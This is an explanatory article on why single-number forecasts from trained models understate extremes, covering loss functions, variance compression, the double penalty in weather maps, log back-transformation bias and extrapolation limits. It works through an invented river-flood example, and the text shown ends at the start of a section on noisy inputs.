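# Why single-number predictions from trained models understate extremes, and how to correct it

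## What does a single-number prediction leave out?

A point prediction is a single number given as the forecast of an uncertain outcome, such as tomorrow's lowest temperature, the height at which a river will crest, or next month's loss on a portfolio. Many machine learning models make predictions of this kind. Developers train them on past cases, adjusting each model until its predictions are close to the actual outcomes on average. These models tend to predict ordinary outcomes well but understate extremes, forecasting floods that are too low and cold snaps that are too mild. Part of this error comes from faults in the models, and part comes from reducing the forecast to a single number.

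Several kinds of AI system now make these forecasts. Weather models trained on decades of past weather predict temperature, wind and rain around the globe, and similar models predict river floods or losses in financial markets. People also ask language models to estimate future expenses or price changes. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) treat this practice as already established.

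### One set of inputs, many outcomes

Two days can give a model the same inputs and still end differently. Rainfall upstream, snow on the ground and yesterday's level all help to predict a river's level tomorrow, but they don't fully determine it. A predictive distribution describes the remaining uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible outcome for the inputs at hand. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should take this form, and lists reasons why people still want single numbers, including reporting requirements, market rules and tradition.

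An invented river illustrates the difference. Its daily level follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, so the level is between 2 m and 4 m on about two days in three. The river floods above 5.33 m, which happens on 1 day in 100. These rare high levels form the upper tail of the distribution, and the rare low levels form the lower tail.

Suppose a model forecasts the level a day ahead and explains 64% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The river's variance is 1, so the model can predict 0.64 of it and cannot predict the other 0.36. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so on any given day the river's level is spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, build their theory of extreme-weather forecasts on the same construction, a predictable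 signal plus normally distributed noise. They point out that real wind and rainfall depart from it. Real rivers do too.

One morning the model predicts 5.00 m, which is below the flood line. The predictive distribution for that day is a bell curve centred on 5.00 m with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and there are two ways to read it.

The first is to pick a level and look up its exceedance probability, the chance that the outcome is above that level. The flood line is 0.33 m, or 0.55 standard deviations, above the prediction, and a normal variable is more than that far above its mean 29% of the time. So the chance of a flood is 29%, compared with 1% when nothing is known about the day.

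The other way is to pick a probability and look up the level. That level is called a quantile, and the outcome stays below it with the chosen probability. For this day the 90% quantile is 5.77 m and the 99% quantile is 6.40 m. Both readings carry the same information, as Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015) explain in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, because the chance of passing the 90% quantile is by definition 10%.

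### Which number does a model give?

A point prediction gives only one summary of the distribution, such as the mean, the median (the level with equal chances on either side), or another quantile. In the river example, the mean and median are the same because a bell curve is symmetrical. Rainfall and financial losses are lopsided, with many small values and a few very large ones, so their mean and median can be far apart.

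The training loss, the formula that turns each miss into a penalty, determines which single number a model predicts. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) list the standard cases in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. If the penalty is the square of the error, the ideal model outputs the conditional mean, the average outcome over all cases with the same inputs. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the ideal model outputs the median. To get another quantile, developers penalise misses on one side more heavily than on the other. For the 90% quantile, each metre by which the river exceeds the prediction is penalised nine times as heavily as each metre by which it falls short.

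Gneiting uses a simulation of a volatile asset price to show how much the choice of score matters. Three forecasters each give one number a day for 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always gives the true conditional mean. An "optimist" says 5 every day, and a "pessimist" says 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist does best when Gneiting divides the error by the forecast. The rankings change because different summaries of the same distribution minimize different scores. A forecaster who knew both the process and the scoring formula in advance would give 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for the last score, a fivefold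 difference. Gneiting concludes that a request for a "best" prediction has no definite meaning until somebody names either the score or the summary.

When people receive a number without a label, they decide for themselves what it means. Before the Red River flood of 1997, the US National Weather Service issued an outlook of 49 feet for Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The river crested at 54.35 feet, according to the *Forecasting Methodology* chapter of the agency's own review. The review's *Executive Summary* puts damage around the two towns at about $3.6 billion.

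The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter checked 12 past outlooks for East Grand Forks and found that the river had reached or passed the equivalent figure in 6 of them. Each outlook also gave a lower figure, which assumed no further rain or snow, and many users took the two figures for a minimum and a maximum. When the agency later moved to crest forecasts, some users took the forecast as a maximum and others as certain. The 49-foot figure also reassured people because it was only 0.2 feet above the record flood of 1979, which Grand Forks had survived. The agency had attached caveats but repeated the same number for weeks, and the review found that many users "developed a false sense of precision".

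With a better label, the towns could have known that a higher crest was about as likely as a lower one. The 49-foot forecast would still have been wrong, because a blizzard in early April added a great deal of snow and the curve that forecasters used to convert water flow into water level failed near record heights. The review recommended that the forecasters look into publishing explicit exceedance probabilities. It also noted that some users wanted a probability distribution, some a single best estimate, and some a range of which they would use only the top. Ten years later, the agency's forecasters stressed the uncertainty of their predictions more strongly, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

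### When to act on a forecast

To decide whether to put up flood barriers, the town beside the invented river needs the probability of a flood, which a single-number prediction leaves out. Suppose that barriers cost C for a day and that a flood without them causes a loss L. Putting up the barriers costs C whether or not the river floods. Going without them costs L if it floods and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost is L times the probability of a flood. Barriers are therefore cheaper whenever that probability exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's AI weather model, uses this rule and credits the decision model behind it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

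If protection costs a tenth of the flood damage, say $100,000 against $1 million, the town should act whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%.

| Model's prediction | Chance of a flood | Average loss without barriers | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m | 1.3% | $13,000 | no barriers |
| 4.56 m | 10% | $100,000 | no difference |
| 5.00 m | 29% | $290,000 | barriers |
| 5.33 m | 50% | $500,000 | barriers |

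So the town should put up its barriers whenever the prediction is above about 4.56 m, more than three-quarters of a metre below the flood line of 5.33 m. Over 10,000 days the river floods about 100 times, and a town that never protects itself pays for all 100 floods. A town that waits for a prediction of 5.33 m has its barriers up for about 12 of them, and its total cost, including the barriers, is equivalent to 90 floods. A town that acts at 4.56 m puts up barriers on about 260 days and is ready for about 60 floods. Some 200 of those days are false alarms, but its total cost is lower, equivalent to 65 floods.

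Other users of the same forecast should act at different predicted levels. A hospital for which evacuation costs a hundredth of the damage should act when the prediction reaches about 3.93 m. A business for which protection costs half the damage can wait until it reaches 5.33 m. No single prediction would let all of them decide by checking whether it is above the flood line.

All of these calculations depend on the 0.6 m standard deviation as well as the prediction. Suppose a sharper model also predicted 5.00 m, but the river level varied around its predictions with a standard deviation of only 0.2 m. The chance of a flood would be 5%, and the town should leave the barriers where they are, which is the opposite of the right decision at 0.6 m. On the invented river, the town could learn the spread once and lower its trigger permanently, but in real weather the spread changes from day to day,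 so a fixed margin will be too wide on some days and too narrow on others.

Users who prefer levels to probabilities can follow the same rule with a quantile. For a cost ratio of 10%, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that acting when the chance of a flood reaches 10% is the same as acting when the 90% quantile reaches the flood line. They also extend the rule to choosing how much protection to build. If each extra metre of barrier costs a tenth of the damage from each metre of water above it, the best barrier height is the 90% quantile, which is 5.77 m on the day when the model predicts 5.00 m.

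The rule assumes that barriers always work and that the town knows its costs. It minimises the average bill over many repetitions, so a town that a single flood would bankrupt has good reason to act earlier.

### Ensembles and calibration

Forecasters don't know the true probability distribution of the weather, so weather services usually estimate it with an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. The *Fact sheet* from ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) describes the usual method, which is to run the simulation many times, each time with slightly different starting conditions and a slightly altered model. The centre put a single-forecast AI model into service in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. ECMWF (2025) explained that although the single forecast is accurate, "there is much more value to users" in the full range of scenarios. According to ECMWF's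 *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the current ensemble produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead.

To get an exceedance probability from an ensemble, forecasters count the members that pass the threshold. If 15 of the 51 simulated rivers pass the flood line, the forecast chance of a flood is 29%. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, calculates its probabilities this way and tests them against the whole range of cost ratios. But with 51 members, the smallest probability above zero is about 2%, so a raw count cannot distinguish a 1-in-100 event from a 1-in-1,000 one.

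The rule for acting also assumes that the forecast probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often floods follow. If the river floods on 29 of every 100 days for which the model gave a 29% chance, those forecasts are calibrated, and the town can use them as they are. If floods follow half of the forecasts that give a 5% chance, a town that waits for 10% will often be caught unprepared. It could still do well by changing its trigger, once it had enough past floods to learn where to set it. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, apply the same idea to single numbers. A prediction of the mean is calibrated if the river averages 5.00 m over all the days on which the model predicts 5.00 m. A forecast can pass such checks over the ordinary range and still be wrong about the chance and size of outcomes beyond a high threshold, so statisticians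 test tail calibration separately.

A forecast can be calibrated and still not be useful. Gneiting and Resin compare a perfect forecaster, who knows the predictable part of the outcome, with one who knows nothing about the day and always states the overall distribution. Both are calibrated. On the river, the second forecaster would announce a mean of 3 m and a 1% chance of flooding every morning, and over the years that 1% would be correct. But because the chance would never reach 10%, the town would never put up its barriers and would pay for all 100 floods.

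## Why does the most accurate single prediction understate extremes?

Even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs will forecast most floods too low, because training steers it towards a central value of the predictive distribution, and central values vary less from day to day than outcomes do. The invented river is above its flood line on 100 days in 10,000, but the ideal model's predictions are above that line on only 18.

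### Squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median

Take one morning and one prediction, x. The outcome Y is uncertain, and m is its mean given that morning's inputs. The miss, Y − x, is the sum of two parts, Y − m and m − x. Squaring it and averaging over everything that could happen gives:

average squared error = variance of Y + (m − x)²

The product of the two parts drops out because Y − m averages zero by definition. No choice of x changes the variance, and the last term is zero only when x equals m, so the conditional mean has the lowest average squared error. On the morning when the river model predicts 5.00 m, its average squared error is 0.36. A forecaster who announced 5.33 m to signal danger would have an average squared error of 0.47, even though the chance of a flood that day is 29%.

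Raising the prediction by one centimetre reduces the absolute error by a centimetre for every outcome above the prediction and increases it by a centimetre for every outcome below. The expected absolute error therefore falls whenever the prediction moves toward the side with more than half of the probability, and it is lowest at the median.

Gneiting proves that, under mild conditions, the only scores that the mean always minimises are the Bregman functions. Each is built from a convex (upward-curving) function φ with slope φ′, and the penalty for predicting x when y happens is φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x). Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. A developer who replaces squared error with another Bregman function changes how heavily misses count in different parts of the range, but the ideal prediction is still the conditional mean.

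### The mean varies less than the outcome

The same trick of splitting and squaring works across days. Call the ideal prediction for each day P, and let M be the river's long-run average of 3 m. A day's departure from the average, Y − M, is the sum of a predictable part, P − M, and a surprise, Y − P. Squaring and averaging over all days gives the law of total variance:

variance of Y = variance of P + average variance of the surprises

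The product term again averages to zero, because P − M is fixed among days with the same inputs and the surprises on those days average zero. The variance of the outcomes is therefore the variance of the ideal predictions plus the variance of the surprises. Since a variance cannot be negative, the ideal predictions never vary more than the outcomes, and they vary less whenever the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. This narrowing is called compression, and it happens here even though the model has no fault.

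The predictable part of the river level's variance is 0.64, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 m, against 1 m for the actual level. The flood line is 2.33 m above average, which is 2.33 standard deviations for the actual level but 2.9 for the predictions. A normal variable is at least 2.9 standard deviations above its mean only 0.18% of the time, so the model predicts a flood on 18 days in 10,000. On every other day, the chance of a flood given the inputs is below one half, so a better model using the same inputs would not find more days when a flood is more likely than not.

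### Two ways to group the errors

On days when the river reaches 6 m, the ideal prediction averages 4.92 m, more than a metre too low, even though the river averages 5 m on days when the ideal prediction is 5 m. Both are true of the same model because the first average groups days by the river's actual level and the second groups them by the prediction.

The river can reach 6 m on a day when the model predicted 6 m, or on a day when the model predicted 5 m and the river rose a metre higher. Predictions near 5 m are about 50 times as common as predictions near 6 m, and an underestimate of a metre is about a quarter as likely as no error. A 6 m day therefore follows a 5 m prediction about 12 times as often as it follows a 6 m prediction.

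The bias given the outcome is the average error over cases grouped by what happened, and the bias given the prediction is the same average with cases grouped by what the model predicted.

| Days included | Average prediction | Average river level | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| River at 1 m | 1.72 m | 1.00 m | +0.72 m |
| River at 6 m | 4.92 m | 6.00 m | −1.08 m |
| River above the flood line | 4.71 m | 5.67 m | −0.96 m |
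| Prediction at 5 m | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 0 |
| Prediction above the flood line | 5.56 m | 5.56 m | 0 |

Complaints that a model understates extremes are about its bias given the outcome. People who look up the forecast after a flood are selecting days when the river mostly rose higher than predicted. But the town has to decide in the morning, when it knows only the prediction, and on mornings when the ideal model predicts 5 m, that prediction is not too low on average.

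Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give a formula for the bias of linear regression at a given outcome. The bias is (R² − 1) times the difference between the outcome and its average, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance the model explains. With an R² of 0.64 and an outcome 3 m above average, the bias is −0.36 × 3 = −1.08 m. The formula is exact when inputs and outcome are jointly normal, as on the invented river. Otherwise it describes the overall trend, and the bias at a particular extreme can be larger or smaller.

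Only a perfect forecast can be free of both biases. If the bias given the outcome is zero, the average of P × Y equals the average of Y². If the bias given the prediction is zero, the average of P × Y equals the average of P². If both are zero, the average of (P − Y)² is also zero, so every prediction is exactly right. Removing the bias given the outcome therefore makes predictions less accurate. Lee and Chen simulated a regression with 500 cases and two inputs, and constrained it so that this bias had no linear trend. The mean squared error rose from 0.248 to 0.372 when the data had little noise, and from 0.994 to 3.011 when they had more.

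That drawback can be acceptable when researchers use predictions as stand-ins for outcomes they cannot observe. In brain-age studies, for example, scientists predict a person's age and then relate the prediction to another variable. Lee and Chen show that if this variable is linked to the prediction only through the true outcome, the estimated association shrinks to R² times its true value.

When a model is judged only on extremes that happened, its predictions fall further short the larger the extreme, even if the model is ideal. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this for any threshold. The ideal prediction is the average of all the outcomes that were possible. Keeping only the cases above a threshold discards the low outcomes, so the average of what remains is higher than the prediction. Raising the threshold discards more of them, and the gap widens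 or stays the same. In the river example, the prediction falls short by 0.96 m on average over all floods, and by 1.18 m over the days when the water passes 6 m. The proof holds for fixed inputs, so the gap may not grow as steadily in curves that pool many places and dates. Still, an ideal model would also fall further short on more severe events, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that a real model is flawed. Other tests are needed to find out whether AI weather models add an error of their own on record-breaking weather.

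### The best spread equals the correlation

The law of total variance describes a model that already outputs the conditional mean. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, start instead from any imperfect forecast and work out how widely its predictions should range. They measure the outcome in units in which its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcome. Expanding the square gives:

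average squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²)

The model's skill determines ρ, and therefore the last bracket. The first bracket is zero when σ equals ρ. So a forecast that correlates 0.8 with the truth has the lowest squared error when it varies 0.8 times as widely as the truth, which gives the 0.8 m found above for the river.

Giving the river forecast its full natural range would raise the average squared error only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40. The increase is larger when the forecast is less skillful. At a correlation of 0.3, a forecast with the full range has an average squared error of 1.40, while predicting the long-run average every day gives 1.00. Shrinking the same forecast to a spread of 0.3 lowers its error to 0.91. Below a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with the full range always does worse than predicting the average, which is why squared-error training suppresses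 whatever a model can barely predict.

### How a misplaced storm blurs the map

Weather models predict whole maps, and a model that is uncertain where a storm will be faces the same arithmetic at every place on the map. Suppose a storm is certain to arrive, adding 20 m/s to the wind in one of two towns, with equal chances. There are three ways to draw the map:

| Forecast of extra wind | Squared error, summed over both towns |
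|---|---|
| 20 m/s in one town, none in the other | 0 or 800, averaging 400 |
| none in either town | 400 |
| 10 m/s in each town | 200 |

The blurred map scores much better, although it shows a half-strength storm in two places, which cannot happen. A sharp forecast that picks the wrong town is penalized once for missing the storm where it struck and again for predicting it where it didn't, which meteorologists call the double penalty. If the storm is equally likely to hit any one of ten towns, the best map under squared error shows 2 m/s of extra wind in each. Under absolute error, the best map shows no storm anywhere, because each town has a 90% chance of not being hit.

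The penalty falls mostly on small features. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, treat a weather feature as a wave of height A that the forecast has shifted sideways. The average squared error is A²(1 − cos s), where s is the shift as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. By this formula a 50 km error costs over a thousand times as much for a thunderstorm system as for a wave that spans a large part of the globe. Leaving the wave off the map altogether costs A²/2. Omission is therefore cheaper than a full-strength forecast once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. (Garg and colleagues use a looser rule of about half a wavelength.)

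Subich and colleagues extend this to whole maps by breaking each map into waves of different lengths. The squared error of the map is the sum of the errors at each length, so the rule for the best spread applies to each length separately. The ideal strength of a wave, relative to its real strength, equals the correlation between forecast and truth at that length. Small features are harder to predict, especially many days ahead, so they fade first. Subich and colleagues saw this during the training of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They tracked temperature patterns about 400 km across, roughly 1.5 km above the ground. The strength of these patterns fell quickly early in training, then partly recovered as the correlation improved, and it stayed close to the correlation.

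Garg and colleagues ran ten AI weather models and compared the detail in their maps with reality. Seven of the models were trained on squared error. Their maps were close to the real ones one day ahead, but by day 5 patterns about 500 km across had less than half their true energy (squared strength) on a standard map of mid-level pressure. By day 15 the same was true of patterns about 1,300 km across. The three models trained on other objectives kept their fine detail, though one, Atlas, had too much of it. The seven models differ widely in architecture, which suggests that training on squared error caused the decline they share. The comparison doesn't show how much of the missing detail was impossible to predict, because models that blurred more than they had to would show a similar decline.

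Maps from models trained on squared error are hard to compare with those from physics-based models for the same reason. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that one run of a physics-based model produces one possible state of the weather, while training on squared or absolute error encourages predictions of the mean or median. In their tests on record-breaking weather, the AI models' errors were mostly misses, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. Subich and colleagues changed GraphCast's loss so that it no longer rewards blurring, and got sharp maps from a single forecast.

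### Lopsided outcomes and logarithms

A long upper tail, which the river's bell curve lacks, is a further source of low predictions. Outcomes such as rainfall and insurance claims have a median below their mean. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median, so its predictions are even lower than those of a model trained on squared error, which predicts the mean. *TranSUN* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial data with a known mean. The model trained on absolute error was 15% and 56% too low on two distributions with a long upper tail, and 4% and 10% too high on two with a long lower tail.

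Developers often run into the same problem even when they don't use absolute error. A few huge values can dominate squared error and make training unstable, so they train the model to predict the logarithm of the outcome and then convert the prediction back. The converted prediction understates the mean. Suppose a claim will cost either $100 or $10,000, with equal chances. The base-10 logarithms are 2 and 4, and their mean of 3 converts back to $1,000, while the true mean cost is $5,050.

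The understatement comes from undoing the logarithm, because the exponential curve bends upward. On the natural-log scale, a claim that lands 1 above the prediction is 2.72 times as large as predicted, and a claim that lands 1 below is 0.37 times as large. These errors cancel on the log scale, but in dollars the two claims average 1.54 times the prediction. If the log-scale errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, converting the prediction back to dollars gives the median, and the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. *TranSUN* includes a proof that the error has the same direction for any transformation whose reverse curves upward, such as a logarithm or a square root.

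| Standard deviation of the errors on the log scale | True mean as a multiple of the converted prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 7.39 |

The same problem arises in medical statistics. *Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis* gives an example in which the log risk ratio averages 0.58 across studies. This converts to a risk ratio of 1.79, which is the median of the effects. Their mean is higher, but readers may take 1.79 to mean that the risk is 79% higher on average.

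Naihua Duan published a correction in 1983 that does not assume a bell curve. For each past case, the modeller subtracts the predicted logarithm from the actual one and applies the exponential to the difference. They then average the results and multiply every converted prediction by that average, which Duan called the smearing estimate. If three past errors were +1, 0 and −1, the factor would be (2.72 + 1 + 0.37) / 3, or 1.36.

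Avanzi, Lambrianidis and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data*, applied the correction to neural networks that predict the final cost of insurance claims. They used simulated portfolios of about 30,000 claims each and calculated the factor on claims held back from training. They call the factor "quite blunt" but found it crucial for getting the total cost right. On a public dataset, Yu, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and actual totals was 35% of the predicted total without correction, 13% with the bell-curve formula, and under 2% with Duan's factor.

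A single factor can still be wrong for particular cases because the spread of the errors may depend on the inputs, as *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) points out. Suppose half the claims have a log-scale spread of 0.5 and half a spread of 1.5, with the same median. The two groups need factors of 1.13 and 3.08. Duan's method gives both 2.11, so the total is right, but the predictions are 86% too high for the low-spread claims and 32% too low for the high-spread claims, which produce the largest losses. A separate factor for each group would fix this example, and *Evaluating the administration costs of biologic drugs* describes factors of that kind.

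Even a perfect correction only restores the conditional mean, which is compressed for the same reasons as in the river example. With a log-scale spread of 1, the corrected prediction is higher than the outcome 69% of the time, but 1 outcome in 100 is more than six times the prediction. This compression is easy to confuse with the error from converting log predictions back to the original scale. Yu, Liu and colleagues grouped orders on an e-commerce platform by their actual value and found that the log-trained model's shortfall grew with order value. Part of that growth must come from the conversion, since their own method reduced it, but even an ideal model would show a growing shortfall when orders are grouped by actual value.

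### What the loss does to general-purpose forecasters

Time-series foundation models are trained on large collections of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity demand, and then forecast new series without further training. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared three of these models trained with different losses. TimesFM was trained on squared error, and Chronos-Bolt on a quantile loss, which generalises absolute error. Chronos divides the range of values into bins and was trained on cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, which rewards putting high probability on the correct bin.

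The test series took only the values 0 and 1. When it alternated regularly, all three models (TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos) forecast it similarly. When each step was random, with equal chances of 0 and 1, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards the mean, 0.5, a value the series never takes. Chronos-Bolt's moved towards a median, which in this case can be any number from 0 to 1. Chronos's mostly stayed near 0 or 1. The researchers also tested series between the regular and fully random cases, adding randomness in steps and measuring how far each forecast lay from the nearer of 0 and 1. The more random the series, the further TimesFM's and Chronos-Bolt's forecasts moved towards the middle compared with Chronos's.

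The result matches the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt share a basic architecture and similar training data but encode their inputs differently, and TimesFM is a separate model with its own training data. Committing to one value can also increase squared error. On the random series, always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while picking 0 or 1 gives 0.5. In another test, on a smooth wave with added outliers, Chronos's errors varied more than Chronos-Bolt's because it sometimes forecast an outlier of its own.

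Predicting the most likely value does not help with rare extremes either. In the river example, the most likely level is the same as the mean. For a lopsided loss with a log-scale spread of 1, the most likely value is only 0.37 times the median, which is lower than both the median and the mean. Cross-entropy training helps with extremes only if the user reads the probabilities that the model gives to the high bins.

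## What makes real models compress the range further than that?

Real models' predictions often span a narrower range than even the ideal river model's would. A simple check on past forecasts helps developers find this extra compression, and they can undo some of it.

### How to detect extra compression

The check fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the prediction, using cases not used in training. The line's slope is the covariance of predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions. For the ideal river model both are 0.64, so the slope is 1. When the model's prediction is a metre higher, the river is a metre higher on average.

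Suppose another model finds the same pattern but predicts only 80% of each departure from the 3 m average. When the ideal model predicts 5.00 m, this one predicts 4.60 m. The river still averages 5.00 m on those days, so a predicted departure of 1.60 m corresponds to an average actual departure of 2.00 m, and the slope of actual against predicted departures is 1.25. Multiplying every predicted departure by 1.25 would remove the extra compression.

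| River model | Prediction when the ideal model predicts 5.00 m | Slope of outcomes on predictions | Slope of predictions on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5.00 m | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Reports 80% of each departure | 4.60 m | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Stretched to the river's full range | 5.50 m | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A slope of 1 means the predictions are compressed only as much as their skill makes unavoidable. A slope above 1 means the model compresses too much, and a slope below 1 means its predictions spread too widely. With the 80% model, the prediction would reach the town's trigger of 4.56 m only when the chance of a flood was 26%, instead of 10%.

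Medical statisticians run the same check on models that predict patients' risks. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) call the result the calibration slope in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*.

The last column of the table swaps the two variables, so it shows the bias given the outcome, which even the ideal model has. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, treat a model as unbiased when its slope in this direction is 1. In their opening simulation, the inputs explain two-thirds of the variance, so even a perfect fit would have a slope of about 0.67. A shortfall from 1 therefore mixes avoidable and unavoidable compression.

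### Penalties on model size

A model with many adjustable coefficients can fit chance patterns in its training data. Those patterns don't appear in new cases, so the model's predictions for those cases are too extreme. Developers guard against this by adding a penalty for large coefficients to the training loss, which pulls the predictions toward the average.

With one input x, the model predicts b times x, with x and y measured as departures from their averages. Training minimises the sum of (y − bx)² plus λb², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

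b = Σxy / (Σx² + λ) = unpenalised b × 1 / (1 + λ/Σx²)

If λ is a quarter of Σx², the factor is 0.8, and an otherwise ideal river model becomes the one with a slope of 1.25. The best penalty removes only the excess spread, but it is easy to overshoot because doing so adds little error. In the river example, reporting 80% of each predicted departure raises the average squared error only from 0.36 to 0.39. A fixed penalty matters less as the data grow, because each new case adds to Σx² while λ stays the same.

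Lee and Chen compared two penalised methods, lasso and kernel ridge regression, with two tree-based methods, XGBoost and random forests. They trained each on 100 simulated cases, tested it on 100 new ones, and repeated this 100 times. When the relationship was linear, the slope of predictions on outcomes fell short of 1 by 0.39 for kernel ridge regression, 0.56 for lasso, 0.68 for XGBoost and 0.75 for the random forest. Some shortfall was unavoidable for all four, but kernel ridge regression had both the least compression and the smallest error, so the other three compressed more than necessary.

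The experiment also shows why the check needs new cases. On its own training data, XGBoost's shortfall was only 0.02.

### Few extreme cases, and averaging in trees

In 1,000 days of river data, the ideal prediction passes the flood line on only about two. If a model were a metre too low on all such days, its average squared error would rise by about half a percent. Training therefore does little to correct these errors, and a model with any kind of smoothing will pull its predictions for those days toward the values of more ordinary days nearby.

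A decision tree can never predict a higher level than the highest in its training data. It sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about the inputs, such as whether more than 40 mm of rain fell. Its prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same ceiling.

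In practice, averaging keeps predictions well below the ceiling. Suppose a tree learns from 1,000 days and puts the 50 days with the highest expected levels in one leaf. It predicts about 4.65 m for all of them, although the highest level in 1,000 days is usually above 6 m. More data helps here, since with 10,000 days and the same leaf size the top leaf averages about 5.31 m. Smaller leaves help too, but each tree in a random forest learns from a random resample that omits about 37% of the training days, so even for the record day's inputs the forest averages the record with less extreme levels from similar days. The random forest compressed the range the most in all three of Lee and Chen's simulated settings.

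The slope can stay near 1 despite this fault, because the river averages about 4.65 m on the days that the tree puts in its top leaf. The tree is less accurate because it doesn't separate a 4.4 m day from a 5.6 m day, but a developer would notice this only by comparing its error with that of another model that uses the same inputs.

Boosting, the method behind XGBoost, instead fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026, *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*). The final prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs, so it can exceed the training maximum. Suppose heavy rain and snowmelt each raised the river from 3 m to 5 m in the training data but never occurred together. Boosted trees that each split on one input would predict 7 m for a day with both, while a forest could not go above 5 m. But like a forest, boosted trees treat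 any rainfall beyond the training range as if it were the heaviest rain in the training data.

In trees, penalties shrink leaf values more when data are scarce. McCoy and colleagues use Bayesian additive regression trees, a relative of boosting that assumes at the start that each leaf's value is close to zero. A leaf with n training cases keeps a share n/(n + c) of their average, where c depends on the noise and the strength of that assumption. If c is 10, a leaf with 1,000 cases keeps 99% of its value, and a leaf with 5 cases keeps a third. The extreme leaves usually have the fewest cases.

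### Outside the range of the data

Neural networks have no fixed ceiling on their predictions. Engelke and colleagues point out that such flexible models make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, so their behaviour is arbitrary where data are missing. Some networks level off, and this can be due simply to the shape of their internal units. A tanh unit, for example, has an S-shaped response that never exceeds 1.

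Suppose a river rises 1 m for every 50 mm of rain, and a network trained on days with up to 100 mm has learned the curve 4 × tanh(rain/200).

| Rain | Actual rise | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 1.0 m | 0.98 m |
| 100 mm | 2.0 m | 1.85 m |
| 300 mm | 6.0 m | 3.62 m |
| 600 mm | 12.0 m | 3.98 m |

The curve fits well within the range of the data and is far too low beyond it. Networks built from ReLU units, which respond in straight lines, continue in a straight line far from the data, and that line can be too flat or too steep. Researchers disagree about whether AI weather models level off near the most extreme weather in their training data.

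A cap of this kind barely changes the overall slope. A river model that matched the ideal one up to 4.65 m, and predicted 4.65 m on every higher day, would have a slope of 1.02. But the river would average 4.94 m on the days when the model predicted 4.65 m. If there are enough high predictions, comparing their average with the average outcome for the same cases can reveal the gap.

### Training over several forecast steps

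AI weather models commonly forecast a few hours ahead, then use that forecast as input for the next step. To keep errors from building up, developers often train the model to reduce its errors several steps ahead. This can compress the short-range forecast more than necessary.

Suppose that a river model's only input is today's level, which has a correlation of 0.8 with tomorrow's level and 0.4 with the level on the day after. The model multiplies today's departure from average by a number a, and applies the same step again to get the second day, which gives a². In units where the river's variance is 1, the average squared errors are:

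one day ahead: (a − 0.8)² + 0.36

two days ahead: (a² − 0.4)² + 0.84

For tomorrow alone, the best a is 0.8, but that gives a multiplier of 0.64 for the second day, when the best is 0.4. Training on the sum of both errors gives a = 0.69. If the river is at 5.00 m today, the model predicts 4.38 m for tomorrow instead of 4.60 m, and its slope one day ahead is 1.16. Its second-day forecasts are still too spread out, with a slope of 0.84.

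The conflict arises because the model has to use a single rule for both days, and that rule cannot fit both. If the two-day correlation were 0.64, a = 0.8 would be best for each, and training on two steps would not make either forecast worse. A more flexible model with more inputs may come closer to that case.

### Noisy inputs

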